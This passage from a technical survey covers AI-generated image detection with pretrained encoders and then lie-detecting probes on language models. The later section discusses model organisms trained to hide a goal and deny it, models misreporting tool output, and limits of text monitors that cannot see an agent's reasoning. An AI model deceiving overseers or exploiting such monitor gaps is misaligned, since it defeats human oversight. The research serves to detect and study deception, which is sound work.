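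### Combining engineered and pretrained features

If engineered and pretrained features contain different information, a detector that uses both should outperform one that uses either alone. El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Two Views, One Truth* by combining XLSR-53, an encoder in the wav2vec 2.0 family, with each of the three kinds of cepstral coefficients. They trained the detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and averaged the equal error rate over four test sets, one from the same collection and three from elsewhere.

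Used alone, cepstral coefficients had average errors of 29% to 32%, and the encoder had 10.87%. Every combination of the two did better than the encoder alone. The best one used an attention mechanism to select which parts of the CQCC features to use at each moment, based on the encoder's features. It reduced the average error to 6.80%, which El Kheir and colleagues report as a 38% reduction. The error fell from 14.0% to 6.0% on In-the-Wild and from 23.9% to 18.1% on ASVspoof 5. Joining the two sets of features without attention gave an average of about 8%, so most of the gain did not depend on the attention mechanism. In a version with learned weights for each source, the cepstral features received 15% to 22% of the weight.

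The cepstral features may not account for the whole improvement. The combined systems contain extra trainable parts, and El Kheir and colleagues did not test the encoder with equivalent additions but no cepstral input. Their results for the encoder alone on two of the datasets also match those of a previously published system, so the baseline may have been trained differently from the new detectors. Finally, they appear to have continued training the encoder instead of freezing it, so the experiment does not show that a frozen encoder lacks the information that the cepstral features supply.

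Still, Cozzolino and colleagues found much the same with images, where adding a detector of fine pixel traces improved a detector based on CLIP. In both cases the pretrained features accounted for most of the accuracy on unseen sources, and adding the older kind of cue helped even though it transferred poorly by itself. Neither experiment used the strongest encoders of 2026, and Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from such additions in images. When they rebuilt AIDE, a detector that adds frequency cues to a pretrained network, around the Perception Encoder, its accuracy on Chameleon rose from 57.4% to 91.4%. A linear layer on the Perception Encoder alone reached 95.9%.

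## Why do pretrained features transfer to new fakes, and where do they fail?

Some researchers attribute the success of recent encoders to AI-generated images in their pretraining data. The data came from a web that already contained many such images, so an encoder may have learned to represent them before anyone built a detector on it. Others attribute the success to a statistical difference between generated images and photographs that many generators share and that a good general representation of images would capture. Both explanations can be right, since an encoder may have learned this difference from generated images in its pretraining data. The evidence for the first explanation is good for encoders trained on images and text, but weaker for DINOv3, which does best on unfamiliar images.

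Detectors built on pretrained features still miss many fakes that someone has photographed from a screen and about half of all edits to part of an image. They also miss nearly all photographs that have only passed through a generator's compression stage.

### Fakes in the pretraining data

AI-generated images spread across the web while developers were gathering data for the newer encoders. Zhou and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for Civitai and Liblib, two large AI image-generation sites. The number of archived addresses from these sites grew rapidly from 2023. CLIP came out in early 2021, before this growth, while MetaCLIP 2, the Perception Encoder and DINOv3 came out in 2025. But the archive only shows what developers could have collected, so it can't confirm what any particular encoder was trained on.

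Encoders trained on images and text allow a more direct check because they place images and phrases in the same vector space, so researchers can measure which phrase lies closest to an image. In *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,000 fake images from each of several collections. The candidate phrases described authenticity ("AI generated", "authentic"), content ("sunset", "portrait") or source ("Midjourney"). For the fakes in Chameleon, the closest phrase was "modern design" in CLIP but "AI generated" in MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder. In SigLIP 2, another encoder from 2025, it was "genuine". SigLIP 2's developers trained it on data gathered in 2022, so the age of the data seems to matter more than the age of the model.

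Some of these matches are weaker evidence of exposure than they seem, because a model can evidently match images to a generator's name without having seen any of that generator's output. For recent images from a Reddit forum for Midjourney users, the closest label in the Perception Encoder and both MetaCLIP models was "midjourney_images", which Zhou and colleagues call definitive evidence of exposure. But the same label came second in CLIP, which came out more than a year before Midjourney.

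*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* provides stronger evidence because it uses the phrases themselves as a detector, with no labelled examples. The method marks an image as fake if its vector is closer to the vector for "AI generated" than to the one for "a real photo". Across nine sets of in-the-wild images, it was 86.5% accurate with the Perception Encoder, slightly better than an ordinary linear classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes (84.8%). With MoEViE, a 2026 encoder, the phrase method was 91.6% accurate and the linear classifier 81.4%.

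The researchers then used the two phrase vectors as starting weights for a linear classifier and trained it. Accuracy rose to 92.9% with the Perception Encoder and 98.5% with MoEViE. Starting with the two phrases swapped cut accuracy to below 40%, and unrelated phrases such as "sunset" and "landscape" gave no consistent benefit. The encoders probably learned to link "AI generated" to the right images from captions in their pretraining data.

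This also helps explain why *SSAFE* found clearer groups of real and fake images in the Perception Encoder than in DINOv3, even though an ordinary linear classifier does better in the wild on DINOv3. The Perception Encoder's features probably contain the distinction between real and fake, but a classifier that starts from random weights and learns from a single generator doesn't find the best direction for separating them.

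Linking fakes to the phrase "AI generated" is neither necessary nor sufficient for good detection, though. With an ordinary linear classifier, SigLIP 2 averaged 82.2% on the in-the-wild collections that Zhou and colleagues used, even though it matched Chameleon's fakes most closely to "genuine". MetaCLIP averaged only 65.4%, although it did link fakes to "AI generated". The classifier that Ojha and colleagues built on CLIP transferred to latent diffusion models even though CLIP's pretraining data are older than those models, so some transfer happens without exposure to such fakes in pretraining.

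DINOv3 learned from images alone, so captions can't explain its success. Zhou and colleagues tested whether exposure to AI-generated images during pretraining could, by comparing two versions with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture. One was trained on 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images, which include no AI-generated pictures. With a linear classifier on top, the web version caught 89.5% of Chameleon's fakes, while the satellite version caught 12.1%. On GenImage, the web version's accuracy was about 96% and the satellite version's was 70.6%.

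This comparison can't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the ability depends entirely on exposure to generated images. Satellite data also lack faces, rooms, animals and nearly everything else that people photograph, so the satellite version may just describe ordinary images badly. A controlled experiment would pretrain the same model twice on the same web images, once with the AI-generated ones removed. No one has run this experiment, and Zhou and colleagues say they lacked the resources to retrain models of this size. Elsewhere in the paper, they disclaim any definitive causal conclusion.

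### Images from after the cutoff

If exposure explains all of the transfer, detectors should fail on images that their encoders can't have seen. Zhou and colleagues built the WebAIG-25 dataset in 2025 to test this. Its fakes are images that people posted to the Midjourney forum after the training cutoff of every encoder in the test. Its real images are private campus photographs that had never been online. The table shows percentages for linear classifiers on frozen encoders and for the engineered detector NPR.

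| Detector | Real photographs labelled correctly | Fakes caught | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NPR | 93.5 | 34.9 | 64.2 |
| CLIP | 46.7 | 71.1 | 58.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.5 | 55.8 | 62.7 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 27.4 | 75.4 | 51.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 44.4 | 91.7 | 68.1 |
| DINOv3 | 97.5 | 91.4 | 94.5 |

The averages for MetaCLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder are far below their Chameleon scores of 93.0% and 95.9%, and Zhou and colleagues took the drop as a sign that these encoders rely on exposure. The separate figures for real and fake images don't fit that reading well. The Perception Encoder caught 91.7% of the new fakes, close to its 94.8% on Chameleon. Its average fell because it flagged more than half of the private photographs as fake. MetaCLIP 2 caught fewer fakes than before, down from 91.3% to 75.4%, but most of the drop in its average also came from false alarms.

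Lack of exposure to new fakes can't explain false alarms on real photographs. Perhaps these encoders represent a photograph differently if similar ones were in their pretraining data. A simpler possibility is that the threshold was wrong for these photographs because they differ from the ImageNet photographs used to train the classifier. They come from one campus and were probably taken with only a few cameras. AUROC would have helped to distinguish a bad threshold from bad features, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it for WebAIG-25.

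The DINOv3 result is harder to explain by exposure, because the model scored 94.5% on WebAIG-25 even though neither half of that dataset could have been in its pretraining data. But the pretraining data could have included images from earlier versions of Midjourney, so the result doesn't rule out familiarity with the generator.

### Regenerating a photograph without changing its content

*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, by Davide Cozzolino, Giovanni Poggi and Luisa Verdoliva, examines what the detectors respond to. Real and fake images usually differ in subject and style as well as in origin, which makes it hard to isolate the cue. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva avoided this problem by making synthetic copies of real photographs.

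They relied on a deterministic way of running a diffusion model, called DDIM. Such a model works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and has a network that predicts how much of a noisy latent is noise. Let x_t be the latent at step t, β_t the strength of the noise, which grows from 0 for a clean latent to almost 1 at the last step T, and ε̂ the predicted noise. Each DDIM step first estimates the clean latent,

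x̂₀ = (x_t − √β_t · ε̂) / √(1 − β_t),

and then mixes noise back in at the strength that belongs to another step τ:

x_τ = √(1 − β_τ) · x̂₀ + √β_τ · ε̂

If τ is smaller than t, the step removes noise, which is how the model generates images. If τ is larger, the step adds noise. Nothing in the formula is random, so a photograph can go up the noise scale and come back down to nearly the same picture. The experiment had five steps:

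1. Compress a real photograph into a latent with the diffusion model's autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images.
2. Add noise with the formula until the latent reaches a chosen depth k.
3. Remove the noise with the same formula.
4. Restore the resulting latent to a full image.
5. Score the image with a detector, then repeat with other depths.

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva did this with 1,000 photographs from COCO and two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The copies stayed close to the originals up to about half the maximum depth, both pixel by pixel and on a measure of visual similarity. But the detector, a linear classifier on DINOv3, gave the copies average scores above 0.5, the threshold for "fake", at depths where they were still almost identical to the photographs.

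The detector can therefore label an image fake even if it has no distorted hands, impossible objects or typical "AI" style. Compressing and restoring the photographs with the autoencoder alone only reduced the share labelled real from 97.9% to 95.5%, so most of the cue must come from adding and removing noise.

The detector was trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes, and the copies came from that same model and a close relative. The experiment therefore shows what the detector responds to in that family, but not whether other generators leave the same trace.

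### A cue in the coarse structure of the image

An image can be split into low spatial frequencies, which carry the broad layout of light and color, and high ones, which carry edges and fine texture. To find out which frequencies carry the cue, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva paired each photograph with a copy made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 40% of the maximum depth. They then built hybrids by combining the frequencies below a cutoff from one image with the remaining frequencies from the other. The hybrids looked natural because the two images were nearly identical.

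The detector's score depended mainly on the low frequencies. When an image combined regenerated low frequencies with real high frequencies, it scored as increasingly fake as the cutoff between them rose to 0.25 on the paper's scale, and then the score leveled off. In the opposite test, replacing only a copy's frequencies below 0.05 with those of the original photograph changed the verdict from fake to real. Both results held for DINOv3, DINOv3 with LoRA and MetaCLIP 2. The test included only copies that the detector had called fake, so it doesn't show why the detector missed others.

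This fits the earlier finding that frozen encoders keep working on images that have lost their fine detail, where NPR and FreqNet fail. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* by damaging images. Their detector compared an image's DINOv3 features with the average features of small sets of real and fake images. On ten commercial generators, accuracy was 16.2 percentage points higher when they kept only low frequencies than when they kept only high ones, at the mildest of three filter settings. Replacing half of the image patches with their average color lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Shuffling patches within small neighborhoods lowered it by 5.6 points on average, and by up to 11.1 on one generator. When they blurred the images and shuffled all the patches, the detector did little better than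 chance.

They infer that DINOv3 picks up inconsistencies in perspective, lighting and layout, which are similar across generators. That may be true, but some of the drop could come from the encoder representing filtered and shuffled images poorly, because they are unlike anything in its pretraining data. The hybrids avoid this problem. They also suggest that detection doesn't require visible mistakes in the scene, since the regenerated copies kept the layout of the photographs.

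### Less variety than real photographs

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva also looked for a statistical property that regeneration changes, and found that the copies vary less than the originals. They cut the latents into blocks and measured how widely the blocks varied. Suppose the variance along the separate directions is λ₁, …, λ_D, and p_j is the share of the total along direction j. The effective dimensionality is

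ED = exp(−Σ_j p_j ln p_j)

Effective dimensionality is 4 when four directions each have a quarter of the variance, and about 1.2 when one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each. For the copies, it fell as depth increased, reached its lowest point at about three quarters of the maximum, and then partly recovered. The average variance also fell.

Detectors could plausibly use low variety as a cue across different generators, because generative models tend to reproduce common patterns better than rare ones. But the researchers measured variety in the latents of the two diffusion models, not in DINOv3's features. They showed that regeneration reduces variety and raises the detector's score, but not that the reduced variety causes the higher score.

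The best evidence that the trace extends beyond Stable Diffusion comes from two generators released after DINOv3 (August 2025). PixelDiT, from November 2025, has no autoencoder and generates pixels directly. Scale-RAE, from January 2026, replaces the usual autoencoder with one built on a pretrained image encoder. A linear classifier on the largest DINOv3 model, trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes, had a rounded AUROC of 1.00 on both. MetaCLIP 2 reached 0.968 on PixelDiT and 0.995 on Scale-RAE, and even OpenCLIP, which has older pretraining data, reached 0.836 and 0.916.

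These scores may be somewhat inflated. The real test images came from RAISE, a collection of camera photographs about 4,300 to 4,900 pixels wide, much larger than the images most generators produce (Pandey, 2026, *Déjà VAE*). Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva resized all inputs to 224 pixels, which removes the difference in size but may leave a difference in sharpness. The way image sizes are matched can change which detector scores higher. In Pandey's comparison of two other detectors, one was 4.4 percentage points ahead when the RAISE photographs were shrunk to the size of the generated images, but 9.7 points behind when they were cropped to that size.

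Even if the scores are accurate, they don't rule out the exposure hypothesis. DINOv3 can't have learned from PixelDiT's images, but it may have learned from older diffusion images with the same lack of variety. The regeneration experiments show what the detector responds to, while the exposure hypothesis is about how the encoder learned to represent it. Detector developers will need new encoders as generators change if the features depend on exposure. If the features instead depend on a flaw common to diffusion models, they should keep working until a generator without that flaw appears.

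### Where the features fail

Zhou and colleagues tested their linear classifiers on several kinds of image that the usual benchmarks leave out. "Recaptured" fakes have been photographed from a screen or a print, and "shared" fakes have gone through a social media app. Autoencoder copies are real photographs that a diffusion model's autoencoder has compressed and restored. Local edits are photographs that a diffusion model has partly repainted. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the detectors flagged. DDA is the specialized detector trained on autoencoder copies.

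| Detector | Original fakes | Recaptured fakes | Shared fakes | Autoencoder copies (Stable Diffusion 2) | Local edits (SDXL) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv3, linear | 93.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 7.9 | 45.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2, linear | 93.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 7.4 | 50.0 |
| Perception Encoder, linear | 94.9 | 54.8 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 52.8 |
| DDA | 89.5 | 29.8 | 53.2 | 99.7 | 46.5 |

#### Recapture and sharing

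When someone photographs a fake on a screen, the result is in one sense a real photograph, and the camera adds its own noise, blur and lens distortion. DINOv3's recall on fakes fell from 93.0% to 64.7% after recapture, though it still labelled 96.4% of recaptured real images correctly. The Perception Encoder's recall fell more, which fits its greater sensitivity to blur in the same study. Detectors based on fine pixel traces lost almost all their recall. NPR's fell from 74.9% to 8.3% after recapture and to 0.2% after sharing.

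The drop in performance on shared images is surprising because these encoders seemed to cope well with compression in laboratory tests. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva found the DINOv3 detector stable under resizing and under JPEG compression down to a quality setting of 55. But they tested each operation separately, while an app may resize, compress and otherwise process an image one step after another. Their tests therefore probably overstate how well a detector will do on a social network.

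#### Autoencoder copies

Zhou and colleagues describe the encoders as essentially blind to autoencoder copies of real photographs. DINOv3 flagged at most 7.9% of the copies from any of the three autoencoders tested, and only 0.4% of those from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva count the same behavior as a strength of their detector, which still labelled 95.5% of such copies as real. Which view is right depends on the purpose. A newspaper checking whether an event took place has no reason to reject a photograph just because it has been through an autoencoder, but a forensic examiner who needs to know whether any part of a generator has processed a file would want to catch it.

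The encoder does contain the information needed to catch such copies. Pandey trained small neural networks on frozen DINOv3 features from 5,000 real photographs and their autoencoder copies. He added blurred photographs, labelled real, so that the networks wouldn't learn to treat every soft image as a copy. In his tests, classifiers trained on ordinary generated images flagged only 15% to 25% of the copies. The networks trained on copies flagged 50% with features from DINOv3's last layer and 98% with features from its middle layers.

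*Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) also found that signs of generation are often easier to detect in an encoder's intermediate layers than in its final output. Zhou and colleagues had used the final output and trained their classifiers on generated images, and both choices contributed to the failure.

Detectors that catch the copies rely on a fragile trace. Resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered the recall of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points, compared with at most 8 for a detector trained on ordinary fakes. The trace is also specific to one decoder, the half of the autoencoder that restores the image. A training-free version of the method caught 94% to 100% of the fakes from four Stable Diffusion models when it used each model's exact decoder, at a false-positive rate of 5%.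 With a nearly identical version of the decoder, it caught 7% to 42%. A developer who wants both kinds of coverage would do better to combine two detectors, which improved results on all three of Pandey's benchmarks.

#### Local edits

The linear classifiers flagged between 45% and 62% of locally edited photographs, depending on the encoder and the editing tool. Zhou and colleagues attribute the misses to pooling, which summarizes the whole image in a single vector. If an edit covers a small part of a photograph, that vector mostly reflects the unedited part.

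A specialized detector called Effort flagged more of the edits, 77% to 80%. But Zhou and colleagues report no false-positive rates for this test, and Effort labelled only 39.4% of real images correctly on Chameleon. It may have caught more edits partly because it labels so many images fake.

### Shortcuts in content and image size

Encoders trained on images and text learn to represent what an image shows. A forensic classifier can misuse that information, for instance by learning that certain people or objects appear more often in the fakes. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, argue that this is a major reason why detectors built on CLIP fail on new data. They suggest that when signs of forgery are weak, the classifier relies on content instead.

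Most of their evidence comes from face forgery. They fine-tuned CLIP on FaceForensics++, a standard set of manipulated face videos, and measured how much higher the cosine similarity between features was for two images of the same person than for images of different people. If fine-tuning had taught the encoder to ignore identity, this gap should have shrunk. In the last layer, it fell from 0.333 to 0.317 on FaceForensics++. On two datasets not used for fine-tuning, it grew slightly, from 0.385 to 0.398 on Celeb-DF and from 0.392 to 0.413 on DFDC.

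Shuai and colleagues then averaged the frozen CLIP features for each person and found the main directions in which those averages differ. If the columns of a matrix U hold these directions, the share of a feature vector f that lies along them is

r = ‖UUᵀf‖² / ‖f‖²

Misclassified images had a higher average r than correctly classified ones on all three datasets. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also removed part of the identity information by replacing f with f − λUUᵀf before training a linear classifier. Setting λ = 0 leaves f unchanged, and λ = 1 would remove the identity component completely.

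Removing content raised the score only slightly, from 66.4 to between 66.8 and 67.8 on Celeb-DF and from 65.7 to between 65.8 and 67.0 on DFDC, depending on λ. Stronger removal didn't reliably help more. Removing most of the content should have made a larger difference if content were the main cause of failure, unless the same directions also carry useful forensic information, as Shuai and colleagues suspect. Their complete method, which retrains the encoder while suppressing content, raised the average AUROC on face videos from 0.934 to 0.963. The results support content as one source of error for CLIP, but they provide little evidence about DINOv3, which can detect regenerated photographs whose content hasn't changed.

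Chameleon, one of the main benchmarks, has a cruder shortcut. Pandey found that all of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 fakes is, so width alone is enough to solve the benchmark. Detectors that resize and crop their inputs don't receive the width directly, but resizing can leave traces that depend on it. High scores on Chameleon are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. DINOv3 also scored at least 94% on the three other in-the-wild collections and on WebAIG-25, so the case for it doesn't rest on Chameleon alone.

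### Should developers adapt the encoder?

Adapting the encoder lets a detector learn cues that the frozen features don't emphasize, but it also lets the detector learn more shortcuts. LoRA made detection worse in Zhou and colleagues' experiments but slightly better in those of Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva. The choice of when to stop training may partly explain this conflict, and differences in training data and metrics may explain more of it.

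Zhou and colleagues trained on the standard version of GenImage, in which the real images are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. An encoder with trainable weights has more freedom to learn this compression difference, which is useless on new data. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva trained on a version corrected for such biases. They also reported AUROC, while Zhou and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold. Nobody has yet varied the training data and the metric separately, so this explanation is untested.

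Both sets of results also vary more than the averages suggest. With the smaller of two LoRA settings, DINOv3 lost accuracy on Chameleon but improved from 97.2% to 97.7% on AIGI-Holmes, a set of images from recent autoregressive and diffusion models. In the study by Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, most of LoRA's benefit came from two generators on which the frozen encoder had done relatively badly. AUROC rose from 0.922 to 0.974 on Adobe Firefly and from 0.962 to 0.987 on Stable Diffusion 3. It hardly changed on the other eight because it was already close to 1.

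The case for light adaptation is clearer for finding which part of an image someone has altered. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept a separate feature vector for each image patch instead of pooling them, and added LoRA and a small network that marks altered pixels. They scored the marks with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are altered with the share of altered pixels that the detector marks. A perfect score is 1.

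With a large and varied training set, their best detector averaged 0.847 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.677 for the best earlier method. With only 5,123 training images from one source, it averaged 0.774 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.530 for the best earlier method. These results support the idea that pooling causes much of the trouble with local edits, rather than a lack of information in DINOv3.

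Yu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA in every comparison, especially with little data. On the small training set, the largest of the three encoders they tested scored 0.681 after full fine-tuning, and the two smaller ones scored only 0.221 and 0.110. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning overwrites useful pretrained features when there are too few examples to learn replacements from.

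The absolute scores are probably optimistic, because Yu and colleagues used test-set results to choose when to stop training. They also tested only on altered images, so the scores don't measure how often the detector would mark parts of an untouched photograph. Many of the test images contain pasted or duplicated regions, whereas newer editing tools often regenerate the entire picture to change one detail, which Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out leaves no boundary to find. The results favor light adaptation over full fine-tuning, but Yu and colleagues didn't test a fully frozen encoder, so their experiment can't establish whether either is better than leaving DINOv3 unchanged.

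## How does a probe on a language model differ from a media detector?

A probe on a language model works much like a linear classifier on a frozen image encoder. The main difference is which network supplies the features. An image detector uses an encoder such as DINOv3 to examine pictures that another system made, while a deception probe uses the activations of the model that may be lying. Those activations might contain information that the model's text doesn't show, which is a reason to hope for more from probes than from media detectors. But it is harder to know which training examples are deceptive, and the features can change whenever developers train the model further.

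### How to build a probe

A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer updates it by adding its own output. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, each vector has 8,192 entries. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 655 million numbers, compared with 768 for an image in CLIP. Developers reduce them in four steps:

1. Run labelled examples through the model and save the activations at one layer (some designs use several).
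2. Choose which tokens to use, for example only those in the model's reply.
3. Pool the tokens, which means combining them into one vector or score per example.
4. Fit a classifier to the result.

Developers usually choose the layer by training a probe on each candidate layer and testing it on held-out training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B for a probe that recognizes conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) searched all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high-stakes conversations. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute, but the evidence is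 thin because deception probes were almost perfect on this kind of data at every layer from 11 to 20.

A linear probe computes the score s_t = θ·a_t for a token with activation vector a_t, where θ is a learned direction. The table shows the common ways to combine the scores of S tokens. In the example, four tokens score −1, 0, 5 and 0.

| Pooling | Score for the whole text | Example |
|---|---|---:|
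| Last token | s_S | 0 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_S) / S | 1 |
| Maximum | the largest s_t | 5 |
| Learned attention | w₁s₁ + … + w_S s_S | 3.4 |

With learned attention, the weights come from a second trained vector q:

w_t = exp(q·a_t) / Σ_u exp(q·a_u)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. In the example, the third token has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others has a weight of 0.1.

The best way to pool a model's token activations depends on where in the text the evidence lies. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and the mean worked well but the last token worked poorly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio found the last token best, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word. Learned attention can also give too much weight to a single word. McKenzie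 and colleagues' attention probe flagged a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

There are two standard ways to find θ. The simpler one subtracts the average activation of the good examples from that of the bad ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The other is logistic regression, the linear classifier described earlier, whose weight vector serves as θ. The difference of means needs no training and works even with a single pair of examples, but it ignores how much each feature varies within a class. Suppose bad examples average one point higher than good ones on two features. The first is otherwise nearly constant, while the second varies by ten points in either direction. The difference of means weights both equally, so noise in the second obscures the difference in the first, whereas logistic regression learns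 to rely on the first. On unfamiliar data, Bajwa and Poesio got their best results from logistic regression for deception and high-stakes conversations, and from the difference of means for sycophancy.

### Training on instructed pairs

Models seldom lie unless someone pushes them to, so developers of deception probes have to create examples. In 2025, researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research introduced a widely used method based on instructed pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the default version, which places a true fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, in two transcripts as the model's reply. In one, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." In the other, "a deceptive person" replaces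 "an honest person".

The developer discards the last five tokens of the reply, which leaves a fragment such as "The blue whale is the...". The developer then trains a logistic regression on the average activation of the remaining reply tokens to predict which system prompt came before them.

Because the two fragments are identical, a classifier given only their words would do no better than chance. Their activations differ because each token's vector also depends on earlier tokens, including those in the system prompt. The developer cuts the sentence short because a complete one would be plainly true even in the "deceptive" transcript. At that point, the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, so the difference in activations should reflect what the model intends to say.

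Cozzolino and colleagues paired their training images for a similar reason, to stop the classifier from using the picture's subject. One image in each of their pairs was fake, but neither transcript in an instructed pair contains a lie. The transcripts differ only in an instruction, which may change more than the model's intent. A probe could learn to recognize that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier, that the model is playing a dishonest character, or that the reply fits badly with the system prompt.

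von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such shortcuts with models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. An instructed-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed the character's. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, it fell to 0.438. The system prompt no longer gave the label away, but the true answers now also disobeyed the prompt and were less likely as replies, so the drop could have several causes.

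Natarajan and colleagues argue that these probes detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. This suggests that the probes learn little about the subject of the facts, but probes that responded mainly to the wording of the prompts would produce the same pattern.

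Other methods avoid some of these problems. A developer can keep the system prompt fixed and pair a reply that repeats information from it with one that contradicts it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) instead follows each reply with a question about whether it was a lie, and trains the probe on the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer.

### Where the analogy with media breaks down

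#### An inside view

A media detector built on DINOv3 classifies another system's output, so DINOv3 has no special information about the correct label. A probe on a language model reads that model's own activations, which could reveal whether the model believes what it says. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) calls a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone exposes it, for example when a model misreports a tool's output, and introspective if recognizing it requires knowing what the model believes.

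The study of introspective falsehoods used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known misbehavior. Two of them denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. A text monitor can't tell identical denials apart without knowing which model wrote them, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Other effects of the two models' training could account for some of this separation, but the probes also ranked false denials above honest ones within most of the individual models.

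Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, more directly measured the advantage of probing a model's own activations, though for correctness instead of honesty. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations for the question or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so another model's activations can predict the outcome without any information from inside the first model.

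When Ashuach and colleagues considered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's on factual questions and none in mathematics. This test may put the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model succeeded now predicts the wrong label. But the same disadvantage applied in mathematics, where there was no gap. Activations therefore seem to contain some private information, though perhaps not much, and not on every subject.

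Probes for harmful requests are closer to media detectors, because the model processes text that a user wrote, just as DINOv3 processes a photograph it didn't produce. The probes' remaining advantage is that they need less extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway, while a media detector has to run an encoder just for detection.

#### Less certain labels

A developer who generates an image knows that it is fake, but calling a model deceptive requires claims about its beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such claims are hard to establish and that there may not always be a definite answer. Labels that concern meaning are also partly a matter of judgment. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of conversations from 1 to 10, and discarded those rated 4 to 7. This makes the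 labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases that a deployed probe would have to classify.

#### Features that move

A media forensics team can choose the encoder that works best and keep it unchanged for years. A probe usually has to work with whatever model the company deploys, and each round of training can change the features the probe uses.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The activations still contained the information, since an affine map (multiplying the new activations by a matrix and adding a constant vector) restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required matching pairs of activations but no labels. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) similarly found that probes retrained after fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance.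 Fine-tuning on privacy did the most damage to probes for private information, so probes may be most at risk when they detect the behavior developers are trying to change.

Other probes have kept working without changes after further training of the language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful prompts from four base models to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes still worked even though the representations had rotated. Harmful and harmless prompts may simply be easy to separate, in which case the direction could change more before a probe failed. These experiments also differ in how they trained the models, so they don't give a general rule for when a probe needs replacing.

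Developers can avoid the problem by passing the new model's text through the old model and keeping the old probe. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) did this, and retraining the probe on the new model's activations instead made no meaningful difference. But the old model then only processes another model's text, much as an image encoder processes images, so its activations can't show what only the new model believes.

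### Baselines for a fair test

A high score on unfamiliar data doesn't show that the activations contributed anything beyond the text. To find out whether they did, researchers need to compare the probe with three simpler methods.

Some classifiers are trained on word counts or other surface features. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases but gives less weight to those that appear in many texts. The TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98 for toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on one model and 0.03 to 0.08 on another.

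McKenzie and colleagues found that word-count classifiers did much worse than their probe on conversations unlike the training data. However, they had removed training examples that were too easy for a word-count classifier, which may have widened the gap.

A probe should also be compared with a text monitor, ideally one that uses the same model that supplies the activations. Otherwise the probe may do better or worse because one model is more capable than the other. A monitor is also easier to beat when it can't see the agent's private reasoning. The monitors in *Telling FIBS* could not see it, while the one that Cooney and colleagues used could.

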